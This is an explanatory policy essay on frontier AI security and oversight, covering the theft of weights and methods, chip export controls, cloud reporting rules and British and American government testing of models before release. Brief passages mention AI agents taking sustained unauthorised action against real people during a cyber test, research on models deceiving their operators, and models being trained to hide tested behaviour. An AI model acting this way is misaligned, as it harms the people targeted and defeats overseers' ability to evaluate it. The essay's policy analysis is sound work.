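A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and stole details of how the company designed its technology. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had not taken information about customers or partners.

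Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI did not inform the FBI of the breach and that the hacker was not thought to have ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo after the breach.

In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. According to the indictment, he copied hundreds of files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with companies in China. He allegedly pasted the contents into a notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He already had access to the files, so he did not need to break in as an outside hacker would have.

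Neither case involved weights, so the July pledge on weights would not have covered either one, even if the companies had signed it earlier. OpenAI's reason for keeping quiet also shows why a company and a government can view a breach differently. The theft of design secrets may help a rival state even if it doesn't harm customers.

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method can be used to build better models, possibly for several generations. The method is useful only to a thief with enough chips, data and skilled engineers, so a criminal gang would usually prefer the weights, while a state with its own AI laboratories might gain more from the method in the long run.

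Methods are also harder to guard. An important idea may fit into a few sentences, so an employee can give it away in conversation without copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up sensitive knowledge so that fewer people know all of it, although this slows research because colleagues can't freely discuss their work. The 2023 pledge concentrated on model weights, the easiest asset to lock away. That focus made sense for keeping a dangerous model from criminals, but it did much less to protect a country's lead over its rivals.

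RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model online. The leak did not require hacking Meta, because the company had already shared the weights with selected researchers.

### Company security since 2023

Outsiders know little about how well companies protect their weights, partly because publishing the details would help attackers. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most frontier laboratories are finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker calls this an informed guess because no one states it publicly.

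If the estimate is right, most of these companies have not yet reached SL3, the level designed to stop attacks by major criminal groups and by a company's own employees. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. In 2023 the companies promised the White House a strong programme against insider threats, which RAND includes among the measures for SL3. Some companies may have the programme without the other measures, but the estimate suggests that the pledge did not solve the problem.

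Work on SL5, RAND's highest security level, is still at the research stage. The newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is trying to turn SL5 into a standard companies could adopt. It also reports that security teams inside the laboratories want better protection but are trying not to slow development. Competition discourages spending on security, as it does other voluntary safety measures.

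Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American systems for enforcing security standards, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They doubt that voluntary measures are enough for AI and compare four ways to improve security:

- a law that sets standards for developers of high-risk models, with inspections and penalties
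- security conditions for companies that want to sell AI to the federal government
- an industry body that certifies its members
- voluntary cooperation, in which the government shares intelligence and helps companies test their defences.

Mitch and colleagues judge that a law offers the best protection against hostile states but burdens companies the most. Voluntary cooperation, the option closest to the July 2023 pledge, burdens them the least but is likely to leave gaps. Voluntary cooperation would be ample for a model that gives a novice some help with an essay, but it is weak for one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in a well-protected browser, as GPT-6 Astra did.

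In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the unpublished weights of the most advanced models and set security conditions for storing them abroad. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply. The Cipher Brief article urged the new administration to consider working with industry on similar requirements for models that companies store or train overseas.

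### The dispute over open weights

Protecting model weights from theft is pointless once a company publishes them, because anyone can then download them. In 2023, the main American example was Meta's Llama 2. Supporters of open release argued that it let researchers outside a few large companies study models closely, including their safety. A hospital could adapt a model without sending patients' records to a technology company. Small firms could build products without depending on a competitor that might raise its prices or cut them off.

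Opponents of open release pointed out that publishing a model's weights gives everyone what a thief would get by stealing them. A company can quickly fix a dangerous flaw in a chatbot it hosts. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, the company can publish a better version, but anyone who has downloaded the dangerous one can keep using it.

Both supporters and opponents of publishing model weights generally accept that publication is irreversible and that openness has benefits. They disagree mainly about marginal risk, meaning how much danger the published weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. For Llama 2, the added danger was probably small, because even GPT-4 gave little or no measurable uplift in controlled studies. The case for keeping weights private is much stronger for a model that can attack well-protected computers by itself.

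Biden's executive order neither endorsed nor opposed publishing model weights. Section 4.6 cited "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks" from publication. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the President on the risks, benefits and possible rules.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises on communications policy, published the report in July 2024. The agency concluded in its *Recommendations* that the evidence on marginal risk was not enough either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the models and keep the option of acting later.

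NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs for each risk, decide in advance which results would be worrying, and prepare possible responses. For example, officials might track how well closed models solve problems in virology experiments. If a closed model reached expert level, they could require safety tests before any company published the weights of a similar model. Closed models are useful as an early warning because they usually gain an ability before open ones do.

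NTIA called the time between the two the "policymaking runway". If the runway is $r$ months and the government needs $g$ months to notice a danger, agree on a response and enforce it, a restriction can work only when

$g < r$

By then, people have already downloaded a model with the dangerous ability. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks. Officials also could not rely on a model's size to decide which models to watch. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although it was too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

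British officials were right in Annex B that open-source models probably wouldn't overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025. But the forecast was less reassuring than it seemed, because an open model becomes dangerous once it matches a closed model that was already dangerous, and Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trailed the best closed ones by only about four months.

Four months is also less than half the time the executive order allowed for consulting the public and writing a report. The government would have to prepare its response before the dangerous model existed, and NTIA's system of warning signs was meant to make that possible. However, Epoch's figure is a general one, and open models could lag much further in a particular ability if their developers leave dangerous material out of the training data.

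A short gap also reduces the value of stolen weights, because a thief who waits a few months may be able to download a model almost as good. Those months could still matter a great deal if the stolen model can break into computers that defenders have not had time to patch.

The strongest practical objection to an American restriction on publishing weights is that many leading open models come from other countries. *Securing AI from exfiltration* describes most of the known frontier Chinese models as completely open. People would still have those models if American companies stopped publishing weights. NTIA recognised that any restriction would depend heavily on agreement with other countries. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan instead encouraged American companies to publish open models.

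### The October 2023 chip rule

A government that cannot steal or download the model it wants can try to train its own. This takes thousands of advanced chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Chips are easier to control than weights because they are physical objects and few companies can make them.

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both its processing power and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its leading chips with slower connections, which it could legally sell in China.

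On 17 October 2023, the Commerce Department removed the test of connection speed. It instead gave each chip a score for total processing performance:

$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$

Any data-centre chip with a score of 4,800 or more needed an export licence. Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The H800 had the same processing speed, so its slower connections no longer exempted it. A further test divided the score by the chip's area, to stop companies from avoiding the limit by selling many small, powerful chips. The department also extended the licence requirement to dozens of other countries through which chips might reach China, and to foreign branches of Chinese companies.

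Nvidia then designed the H20, which does about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 2,370. It was much worse than the H100 for training models, but its plentiful fast memory still made it good at running them.

Critics of the rule argued that it would cost American companies sales, encourage smuggling and give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips. They also argued that better algorithms would make up for fewer chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a country has only $1/k$ of the compute it needs, and relies entirely on this kind of progress to make up the difference, the delay in months is about

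$8 \times \log_2 k$

A country with a tenth of the necessary compute would be delayed by about 27 months. The delay would be useful but not permanent, and the country could shorten it by stealing training methods. Chip controls therefore make such design secrets more valuable to steal, and the July 2023 pledge did not address their theft.

DeepSeek's V3 model is often cited as evidence that the controls failed, but it is better evidence of a gap in the 2022 rule than of a failure in the October 2023 rule that replaced it. DeepSeek trained V3, which competed with leading American models, on H800s, the chips that Nvidia had been able to sell in China until the 2023 rule. The company reported spending only $5.6 million on computing for the final training run. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate of well over $500 million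 for DeepSeek's total spending on hardware.

American policy then became less consistent. In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, but in July it told Nvidia that it would grant those licences. In December, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 to approved customers in China, with the US government taking a share of the revenue. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100, so its score is more than three times the limit set in 2023 to keep such chips out of China.

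### Reporting foreign cloud customers

A Chinese company that could not import H100s might still rent them. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft let customers use chips in their data centres over the internet. The October 2023 export rule covered the sale of chips and did not stop Chinese companies from renting them this way.

Section 4.2(c) of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to propose a reporting rule for American cloud companies. The companies would have to report the training run and the customer's identity whenever a foreign customer used their computers to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. They would also have to stop foreign resellers from offering their services unless the resellers reported the same information. A separate provision required resellers to check foreign customers' identities and keep records such as payment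 details and internet addresses.

Biden relied here on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a President regulate foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The emergency, declared in 2015, concerned foreign cyber-attacks, so the order referred to malicious cyber activity and not to biological weapons or China's general progress in AI.

Until the department set its own conditions, a foreign customer's training run would be covered only if it both used more than 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A foreign customer could therefore have passed 10²⁶ operations on a slower rented cluster without the run being covered. American developers, by contrast, had to report any model above 10²⁶ operations, whatever cluster they used.

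The department published its proposal in January 2024. One objection was that cloud companies often cannot see what customers are doing with the machines they rent. A company can estimate the compute from the number of chips and the hours of use, but a large scientific simulation may look much like a training run. It could find out more by inspecting customers' work, but this would reduce the privacy that many of them pay for. A customer could also avoid detection by dividing the work among several companies or using a false identity.

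Cloud companies also had reason to worry about losing business to foreign competitors with no duty to report. The order told the department to avoid an undue burden on resellers and allowed exemptions for those with good security practices. Reporting was a modest first step because it would not have stopped anyone from renting chips. Without it, the government might not have known that a foreign company was training a frontier model in an American data centre.

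The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require reports of training runs. The revocation did not affect the older idea of checking who rents computing power, which came from an order Trump had signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term.

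## Government testing of models before release

Officials could learn from companies' reports who was training a large model and how much computing power it took, but they had to rely on the company's own tests to judge how dangerous the model was. In 2023 the British government set out to test models itself before companies released them. It had no legal power to demand access, so it had to persuade companies to grant it.

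### Testing, auditing and licensing

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company tests a model before its release. The tester need not be a government. ARC, for example, tested GPT-4. If a tester gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, what happens next depends on who the tester is and what powers they have.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | What follows a bad result |
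|---|---|---|
| Company testing | The developer's staff, or experts it hires | The company decides |
| Independent audit | An outsider who compares the company's work with its promises or with a standard | The auditor reports the failure, and the company usually decides |
| Government testing | Officials, using whatever access the company gives them | Officials inform the company, and the company decides |
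| Licensing | A regulator, or testers it approves | The company may not release the model |

An auditor might never query the model. Under the White House accord of 2026, for example, the auditor checks that a company's controls work. Governments use licensing for new medicines. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) points out that drug companies must meet regulators' standards of evidence and that the regulators have the final say on whether a drug goes on sale.

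Britain chose to test models without licensing them. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the new institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. Ministers hoped that its results would give early warning of the worst risks and help companies and governments make better decisions.

### The claim that only governments can test

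In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, Rishi Sunak argued that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security". He repeated this a week later at the close of the Bletchley summit, as DatacenterDynamics reported. His argument depends on four premises: the relevant knowledge is secret, companies should not be relied on to assess their own models, the government can learn to test models, and testing will affect what companies release.

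The government justified its claim about secrecy by saying that national security tests need "very sensitive knowledge". This is true of some tests, since someone who does not know how a nuclear weapon works cannot tell whether a model has described one correctly. But a tester needs no secrets to see whether a model can break into a simulated network, and private groups such as RAND had already started measuring how much models help with biological attacks. Secrecy also creates a problem for the government, because officials who test a model on the company's computers may reveal a secret to the company just by asking about it.

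The objection to AI companies marking their own homework is that a company that wants to launch a product has a reason to test it leniently. Sunak overstated the problem when he said that only the developers were testing AI for safety. ARC had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and his own Taskforce had announced a partnership with ARC's evaluation team seven weeks earlier. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce had called for tests by "a neutral third party", a role that a university or non-profit could fill just as well as a government. Governments are not always neutral either. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) notes that British ministers had reason not to antagonise AI companies because they wanted their investment.

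The UK government acquired useful skill in testing models, but it has to keep acquiring it as staff leave and models change. In his second report, Ian Hogarth, the chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce, called hiring the team's hardest problem, because the Taskforce could not match industry pay.

The weakest of the four claims is that testing will affect releases. Under the government's design, a company could receive an alarming result and still launch the model the next day. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that Sunak distrusted the companies' own tests but was willing to let them carry on as before. At Bletchley, Sunak defended voluntary measures with the usual argument that laws take time and should follow the science, but neither point is a reason to expect companies to act on the results.

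Sunak's better argument was that only states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, similarly told TIME that a body representing the public should make the important decisions about AI. A private tester could measure a danger well and still have no right to decide how much of it the public should accept. But this argument supports having governments make decisions, and the institute does not decide whether models are released.

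### Building the Taskforce

Sunak's government announced the Taskforce in April 2023, modelled it on the unit that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines, and gave it £100 million. Hogarth described it as "a start-up inside government". He measured its progress by the total years its researchers had spent working on frontier AI.

| Date | Combined experience of the research team | Partner organisations |
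|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years (one person) | None announced |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 years | First partners announced, including ARC's evaluation team |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years | 11 |
| January 2024 | 168 years | Over 20 |

The October figures come from *Frontier AI Taskforce*, Hogarth's second progress report (2023). They show how quickly the Taskforce hired people but don't measure the quality of its tests. A team could add ten years of experience by hiring one person with ten years or five people with two years each.

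The partners brought skills that the civil service lacked. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked with the Taskforce on hacking risks, and Gryphon Scientific was among the groups that worked on other risks. Apollo Research studied whether models might deceive their operators. The Taskforce also helped set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol, because some safety experiments need far more computing power than public researchers usually have.

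At Bletchley, researchers from the Frontier AI Taskforce gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a handful of companies would probably finish training much stronger models in the first half of 2024. The team therefore had only a few months to prepare.

### The negotiations over access

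In May 2023 Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, and each agreed to let the government see new models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access". TIME reports that officials were still trying to work out what this meant. The access could have been anything from a full copy of a model's weights to a link to a chatbot.

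The government asked companies for their models' weights, which would have let officials run the models on their own secure computers and question them about classified subjects without the companies watching. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments would want the same. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

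In September 2023, the Taskforce publicly described the promised access to models as "deep". Government officials worried that a company might watch the tests and train its model to hide the behaviour the testers were looking for. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the government's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. The tests still ran on the companies' machines, and the government had to trust the companies to keep their word.

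### What governments and companies agreed at Bletchley

On 2 November, the second day of the summit, a smaller group discussed testing, and the UK government, as chair, issued the resulting statement, *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States and the United Kingdom) and the European Union. It does not list China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration the day before.

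The statement also names ten companies and laboratories: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth later gave the number as nine, presumably because Google owns DeepMind. Infosecurity Magazine reported eight, and its list leaves out xAI.

The participants "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models. Governments recognised a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries. Under this wording, a government could leave the work to a private laboratory rather than test models itself. Governments also planned to invest in their own testing ability "depending on their circumstances" and to work towards shared standards. They planned to share results with countries where a model would be in use, if they could do so safely.

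The companies accepted responsibility for their own safety testing, but the statement contains no promise from them to hand over a model. It also leaves out nearly everything that an official would need in order to arrange a test:

- whether testers get a chatbot, a version without safeguards or the weights
- how long before release they get it
- which models count as the next generation
- what a company must do if the result is bad.

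The reference to models developed in a government's own country also favours the United States, where most of the named companies are based. Britain could claim the main role in testing models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but much less clearly in testing those from OpenAI or Anthropic.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records an agreement to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". This is stronger wording than that of the testing statement, which does not include the words "state-led". According to the summary, the companies also agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of their next models. Governments had secured a shared intention, which was more than they had in the spring, but readers of the summary alone could easily think that governments had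 secured a right to test.

Some participants wanted to go much further. They suggested that governments might presume a model dangerous until its developer proved otherwise, so that it would have to pass through "gates" before release, which would have been a form of licensing. Others wanted governments to start testing early in a model's training. The participants left both ideas for later summits.

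### The first tests

Vice President Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, and the government set it up within NIST. The next day, Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into the UK AI Safety Institute. The American institute had around a tenth of the British one's budget, and TIME described its offices as mouldy.

In February 2024, Hogarth reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the British institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun testing models before release. TIME later reported that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its release and, according to two people who knew about the test, had found no significant new risks.

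Other companies were slower to cooperate. On 17 May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute cited reports that three of the four major developers had not given the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) the early access it had requested to their latest models. Three days later, AISI described "real engagement" from the leading companies but confirmed only one test of a frontier model before release. It also published results for several unnamed models that were already public, and found that even basic tricks could defeat their safeguards. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* notes that AISI declined to identify the developers, so outsiders could not tell which companies needed to do better.

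Access improved later that year. In April the British and American institutes had agreed to test models jointly, and in August the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Digital Watch's *OpenAI and Anthropic sign AI safety deals with US government* reports that these covered access before and after release, and feedback on safety improvements. The two institutes then tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The AI Security Institute published the joint results in November and December.

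Britain's AI Security Institute had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before launch. In its December 2025 trends report, the institute said it had studied more than 30 systems and had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested. It did not say how many it had studied before release, so the total reflects the institute's experience more than companies' cooperation.

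Google DeepMind did not give the institute early access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025. *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge* reports TIME's confirmation of this and the company's reply that it had shared the model with the institute. Both accounts can be true if the company shared it after the launch. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) reported in September 2025 that there was still no rulebook requiring developers to submit models for evaluation.

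### New names and narrower aims

Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, the same week that the American vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that he had not come to discuss AI safety. The British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, struck what Fortune (2025) called "a very similar note", describing the changes as a logical next step that would help the economy grow. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes CAISI's new mandate as centred on national security.

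The British institute did change, but only to a limited extent. Its 2023 plans included tests for biased outputs and discrimination. The examples of societal risk in the December 2025 report are instead AI's influence over people and its use in critical sectors. The institute still studied people's emotional reliance on chatbots, which is not a traditional security subject. Its work on weapons, hacking and loss of control had been central from the beginning, so the new name mostly described what it already did.

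The two bodies have kept working together, and in 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The AI Security Institute reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models.

### Access in 2026

Under Trump's executive order of June 2026, developers can let the American government preview their most capable models before anyone else. The administration has not published the framework for these previews. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with a briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies can hand over a model up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the finished product.

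Asking for a nearly finished model addresses one of the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaints, that small late changes can make earlier test results irrelevant. But it leaves little time to fix serious problems. Thirty days is also too short for some of the most informative tests. RAND gave its teams seven weeks to plan an attack, and the laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks.

Britain's position weakened that autumn. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first submitting it to the AI Security Institute. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations did get access. The British government avoided criticising the company and, according to The Next Web's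 *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, pointed out that the institute had just tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

Anthropic's decision did not clearly contradict the Bletchley testing statement, which gave the main role to the country where a company develops its models. It does show that an early agreement is of little use to a government that cannot enforce it. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives the EU's AI Office legal power to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them. RUSI reports that companies are reluctant to open their models to that office because it is a regulator. The British institute's lack of power may therefore have helped it gain access to models, but it also leaves the institute unable to compel a company that refuses.

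Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that on 9 September, Anthropic also promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed the cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Three days later, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

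Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and internal use, so they might notice problems like those that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. A test just before release would miss such problems. But a company that invites evaluators in can choose ones it likes and later ask them to leave. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may also become less willing to embarrass it. The pledges would be stronger if the evaluators could publish their findings without the company's approval.

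Moving a dangerous test from a company to a government does not make it safe, because outside testers can also cause accidents. During one of its routine cyber tests, the AI Security Institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Whether testing has changed a release

The clearest example of a government test that changed a model is the British institute's test of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the institute found more than a dozen flaws that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. This probably overstates what users could have done, since novices struggle with laboratory work, but a flaw that exposes dangerous advice is worth fixing. There is no report that the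 fixes delayed the launch, and OpenAI's own testers might have found some of the flaws anyway.

The US government went further in June 2026, when two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, although Altman told staff that the company did not prefer this arrangement for the long term. He hoped for a wider release a couple of weeks later.

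Officials had previewed GPT-5.6, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted to be sure that the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Axios' source attributed the request to the model's general ability, which was similar to that of Anthropic's Mythos, and nobody has published a test result that prompted the request. The case is therefore good evidence that a government review can restrict a release, but weaker evidence that a particular test led to the restriction.

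| Model | Who examined it before release | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | UK institute | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK and US institutes | None |
| o1 | UK and US institutes | None |
| GPT-5 | UK institute | Developer repaired more than a dozen flaws |
| GPT-5.6 | US government | Limited first release |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK institute | None |

Earlier that month, the US government had also cut off access to a model after its release. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Lutnick ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using that model and Mythos 5. The dispute concerned a possible way around the safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not easily comply otherwise. Lutnick relied on export control law, and no testing agreement gave him this power. In 2026, a company deciding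 whether to accept a voluntary test had to consider that the government could stop it from selling the model anyway.

Companies may have made more changes than the published record shows. The British institute often doesn't disclose its results or whether companies acted on them, citing security and companies' intellectual property. There are good reasons to keep an unfixed flaw secret, but few to withhold the number of flaws a company has already fixed. Without such figures, the public has to trust the institute's own account of its usefulness, which is open to the same objection Sunak raised about companies assessing themselves.

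## Where security agencies fit into oversight

Britain and the United States assigned frontier model testing to civilian bodies, although intelligence and nuclear agencies held some of the knowledge testers needed. In 2023 these agencies mostly gave advice. By autumn 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) was deciding which American models had dangerous hacking abilities, and the US intelligence chief was coordinating the government's AI policy.

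### Five roles for an agency

People who want security agencies to oversee AI, or to keep out of it, may have quite different jobs in mind:

- assessing threats, by working out what hostile states, criminals and terrorists are doing with AI
- advising companies on how to protect their models and networks
- testing models with classified knowledge
- using the models, for example to find flaws in an enemy's computers
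- regulating companies, with legal power to make them do something.

A security agency can assess threats without any company's cooperation and give security advice that companies can ignore, but it can test a model only with access to it. An agency that uses a model becomes the developer's customer and may come to depend on it.

Security agencies test AI models before buying them to find out whether they work. This is easy to confuse with safety testing, which examines what a model could do for an enemy. The ability to break into well-protected networks, for example, may please a buyer but alarm a safety tester.

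### The agencies' tasks in 2023

| Body | Task in 2023 | Closest role |
|---|---|---|
| Director of GCHQ, a deputy national security adviser and the chief scientific adviser for national security (UK) | Sit on the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board | Assessing threats |
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Help write the November guidelines on secure AI development | Advising companies |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (US) | Help write the same guidelines | Advising companies |
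| NSA's AI Security Center (US), announced in September | Promote the secure development and use of AI | Advising companies |
| Department of Energy (US) | Build tools to test whether models can help with nuclear, biological, chemical and other threats | Testing |
| Department of Homeland Security (US) | Study how AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction; write security advice for critical infrastructure | Assessing threats; advising companies |
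| Department of Defense (US) | Try out AI that finds and repairs flaws in military systems; commission a study of AI and biological risks | Using models; assessing threats |
| Director of National Intelligence (US) | Advise the Commerce Department on which models and computing clusters companies should report | Assessing threats |

The tasks in the last four rows come from Executive Order 14110. The roles are approximate; the British officials, for instance, advised the Taskforce, not the companies.

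Those three officials held nearly half the seats on the first advisory board. The other four members were the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the family doctor Helen Stokes-Lampard, and the investor Matt Clifford, who was helping to organise the Bletchley summit. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, the team belonged to the science ministry. The ministry's ministers answered to Parliament for the team, and its senior civil servant was responsible for the team's spending. The team's chair reported to the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. GCHQ's director could influence the team's work but did not run it.

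Civilian agencies also led in the United States. The White House assigned NIST to write the testing guidelines and the Commerce Department to collect the companies' reports. NIST's guidelines on red-teaming did not apply to AI used as part of a national security system, so the military and intelligence agencies kept control of the rules for their own systems.

The Department of Energy received the largest testing job because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Biden's order gave it 270 days to plan its testing tools and told it to prepare for models somewhat more capable than existing ones. The order allowed the department to use this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats", an early attempt to separate testing from the government's own use of dangerous abilities.

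In 2023, neither security agencies nor civilian bodies received the power to approve or stop a release. Civilian bodies therefore led only the tests and the paperwork, and companies kept control over their products.

### How Biden divided the testing

Biden's order left the agencies' roles in testing fairly vague. A year later, on 24 October 2024, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* assigned those roles by subject and level of secrecy.

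| Danger | Who leads unclassified tests | Who does classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI Safety Institute | Energy, Homeland Security and the institute were to plan them |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Department of Energy | Department of Energy, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) |
| Models acting on their own | AI Safety Institute | Nobody named |
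| Discrimination and threats to privacy | AI Safety Institute, where appropriate | Nobody named |

Companies took part in all the tests voluntarily. The institute, a civilian body within NIST, was the government's main contact for developers. If any agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would normally tell the company and pass on recommendations. Agencies also had to send it their test results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. A company could therefore deal with one office instead of receiving separate, possibly contradictory demands from the NSA and the nuclear laboratories.

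The U.S. AI Safety Institute ran a group called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the group brought together experts from the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Specialists with security clearances could contribute without their agencies taking charge.

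The biological and chemical row was the least developed. The memorandum allowed 210 days just to produce a plan for classified tests. One difficulty was that a government laboratory investigating how AI might help someone make a biological weapon could appear to be developing one. The planners had to propose safeguards against that misunderstanding and consider how to protect any secret information the tests used.

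The memorandum gave the NSA and the NNSA 120 days to build their tests, so the deadline fell in February 2025, after Trump had returned to office. By then he had revoked Biden's 2023 order, but the memorandum stayed in place until June 2026.

### Testing a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons

Testing models for nuclear risks is the clearest example of why a civilian body cannot do everything. A tester might ask a model how to make one component of a nuclear bomb and get a detailed, confident answer.

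When a tester asks an AI model how to make a weapon, the tester has to find out whether the answer is right. A wrong answer might waste a weapon-maker's time, and a correct one might only repeat a public textbook. The worrying case is a correct answer that the government has kept secret. Only people with the right clearance can recognise it, so the company's staff and most civilian officials could not judge such an answer.

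The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects a category of secrets called restricted data, which includes information on how to design and make nuclear weapons. The government treats this information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. In principle, a model could produce restricted data by combining facts from public sources, even if its developer has never had a classified document.

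Next, the tester has to decide where to run the model. If it runs on the company's servers, the tester's questions alone could reveal secrets. For example, asking whether a part should be made of one metal or another suggests that the choice matters. Biden's memorandum therefore told the NNSA to find technical and legal ways to move models, including companies' private ones, into its own secure facilities. The company then has to trust the government with the model, which the leading developers refused to do when Britain asked for their weights.

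The NNSA was supposed to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of having a model at a suitable level of classification. The plan called for automated tests and questioning by human experts. The testers would try the model as it was and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning it to bring out more of its abilities. If they fine-tuned a copy on restricted data, they would have to protect that copy as carefully as the data, because someone might extract the data from it.

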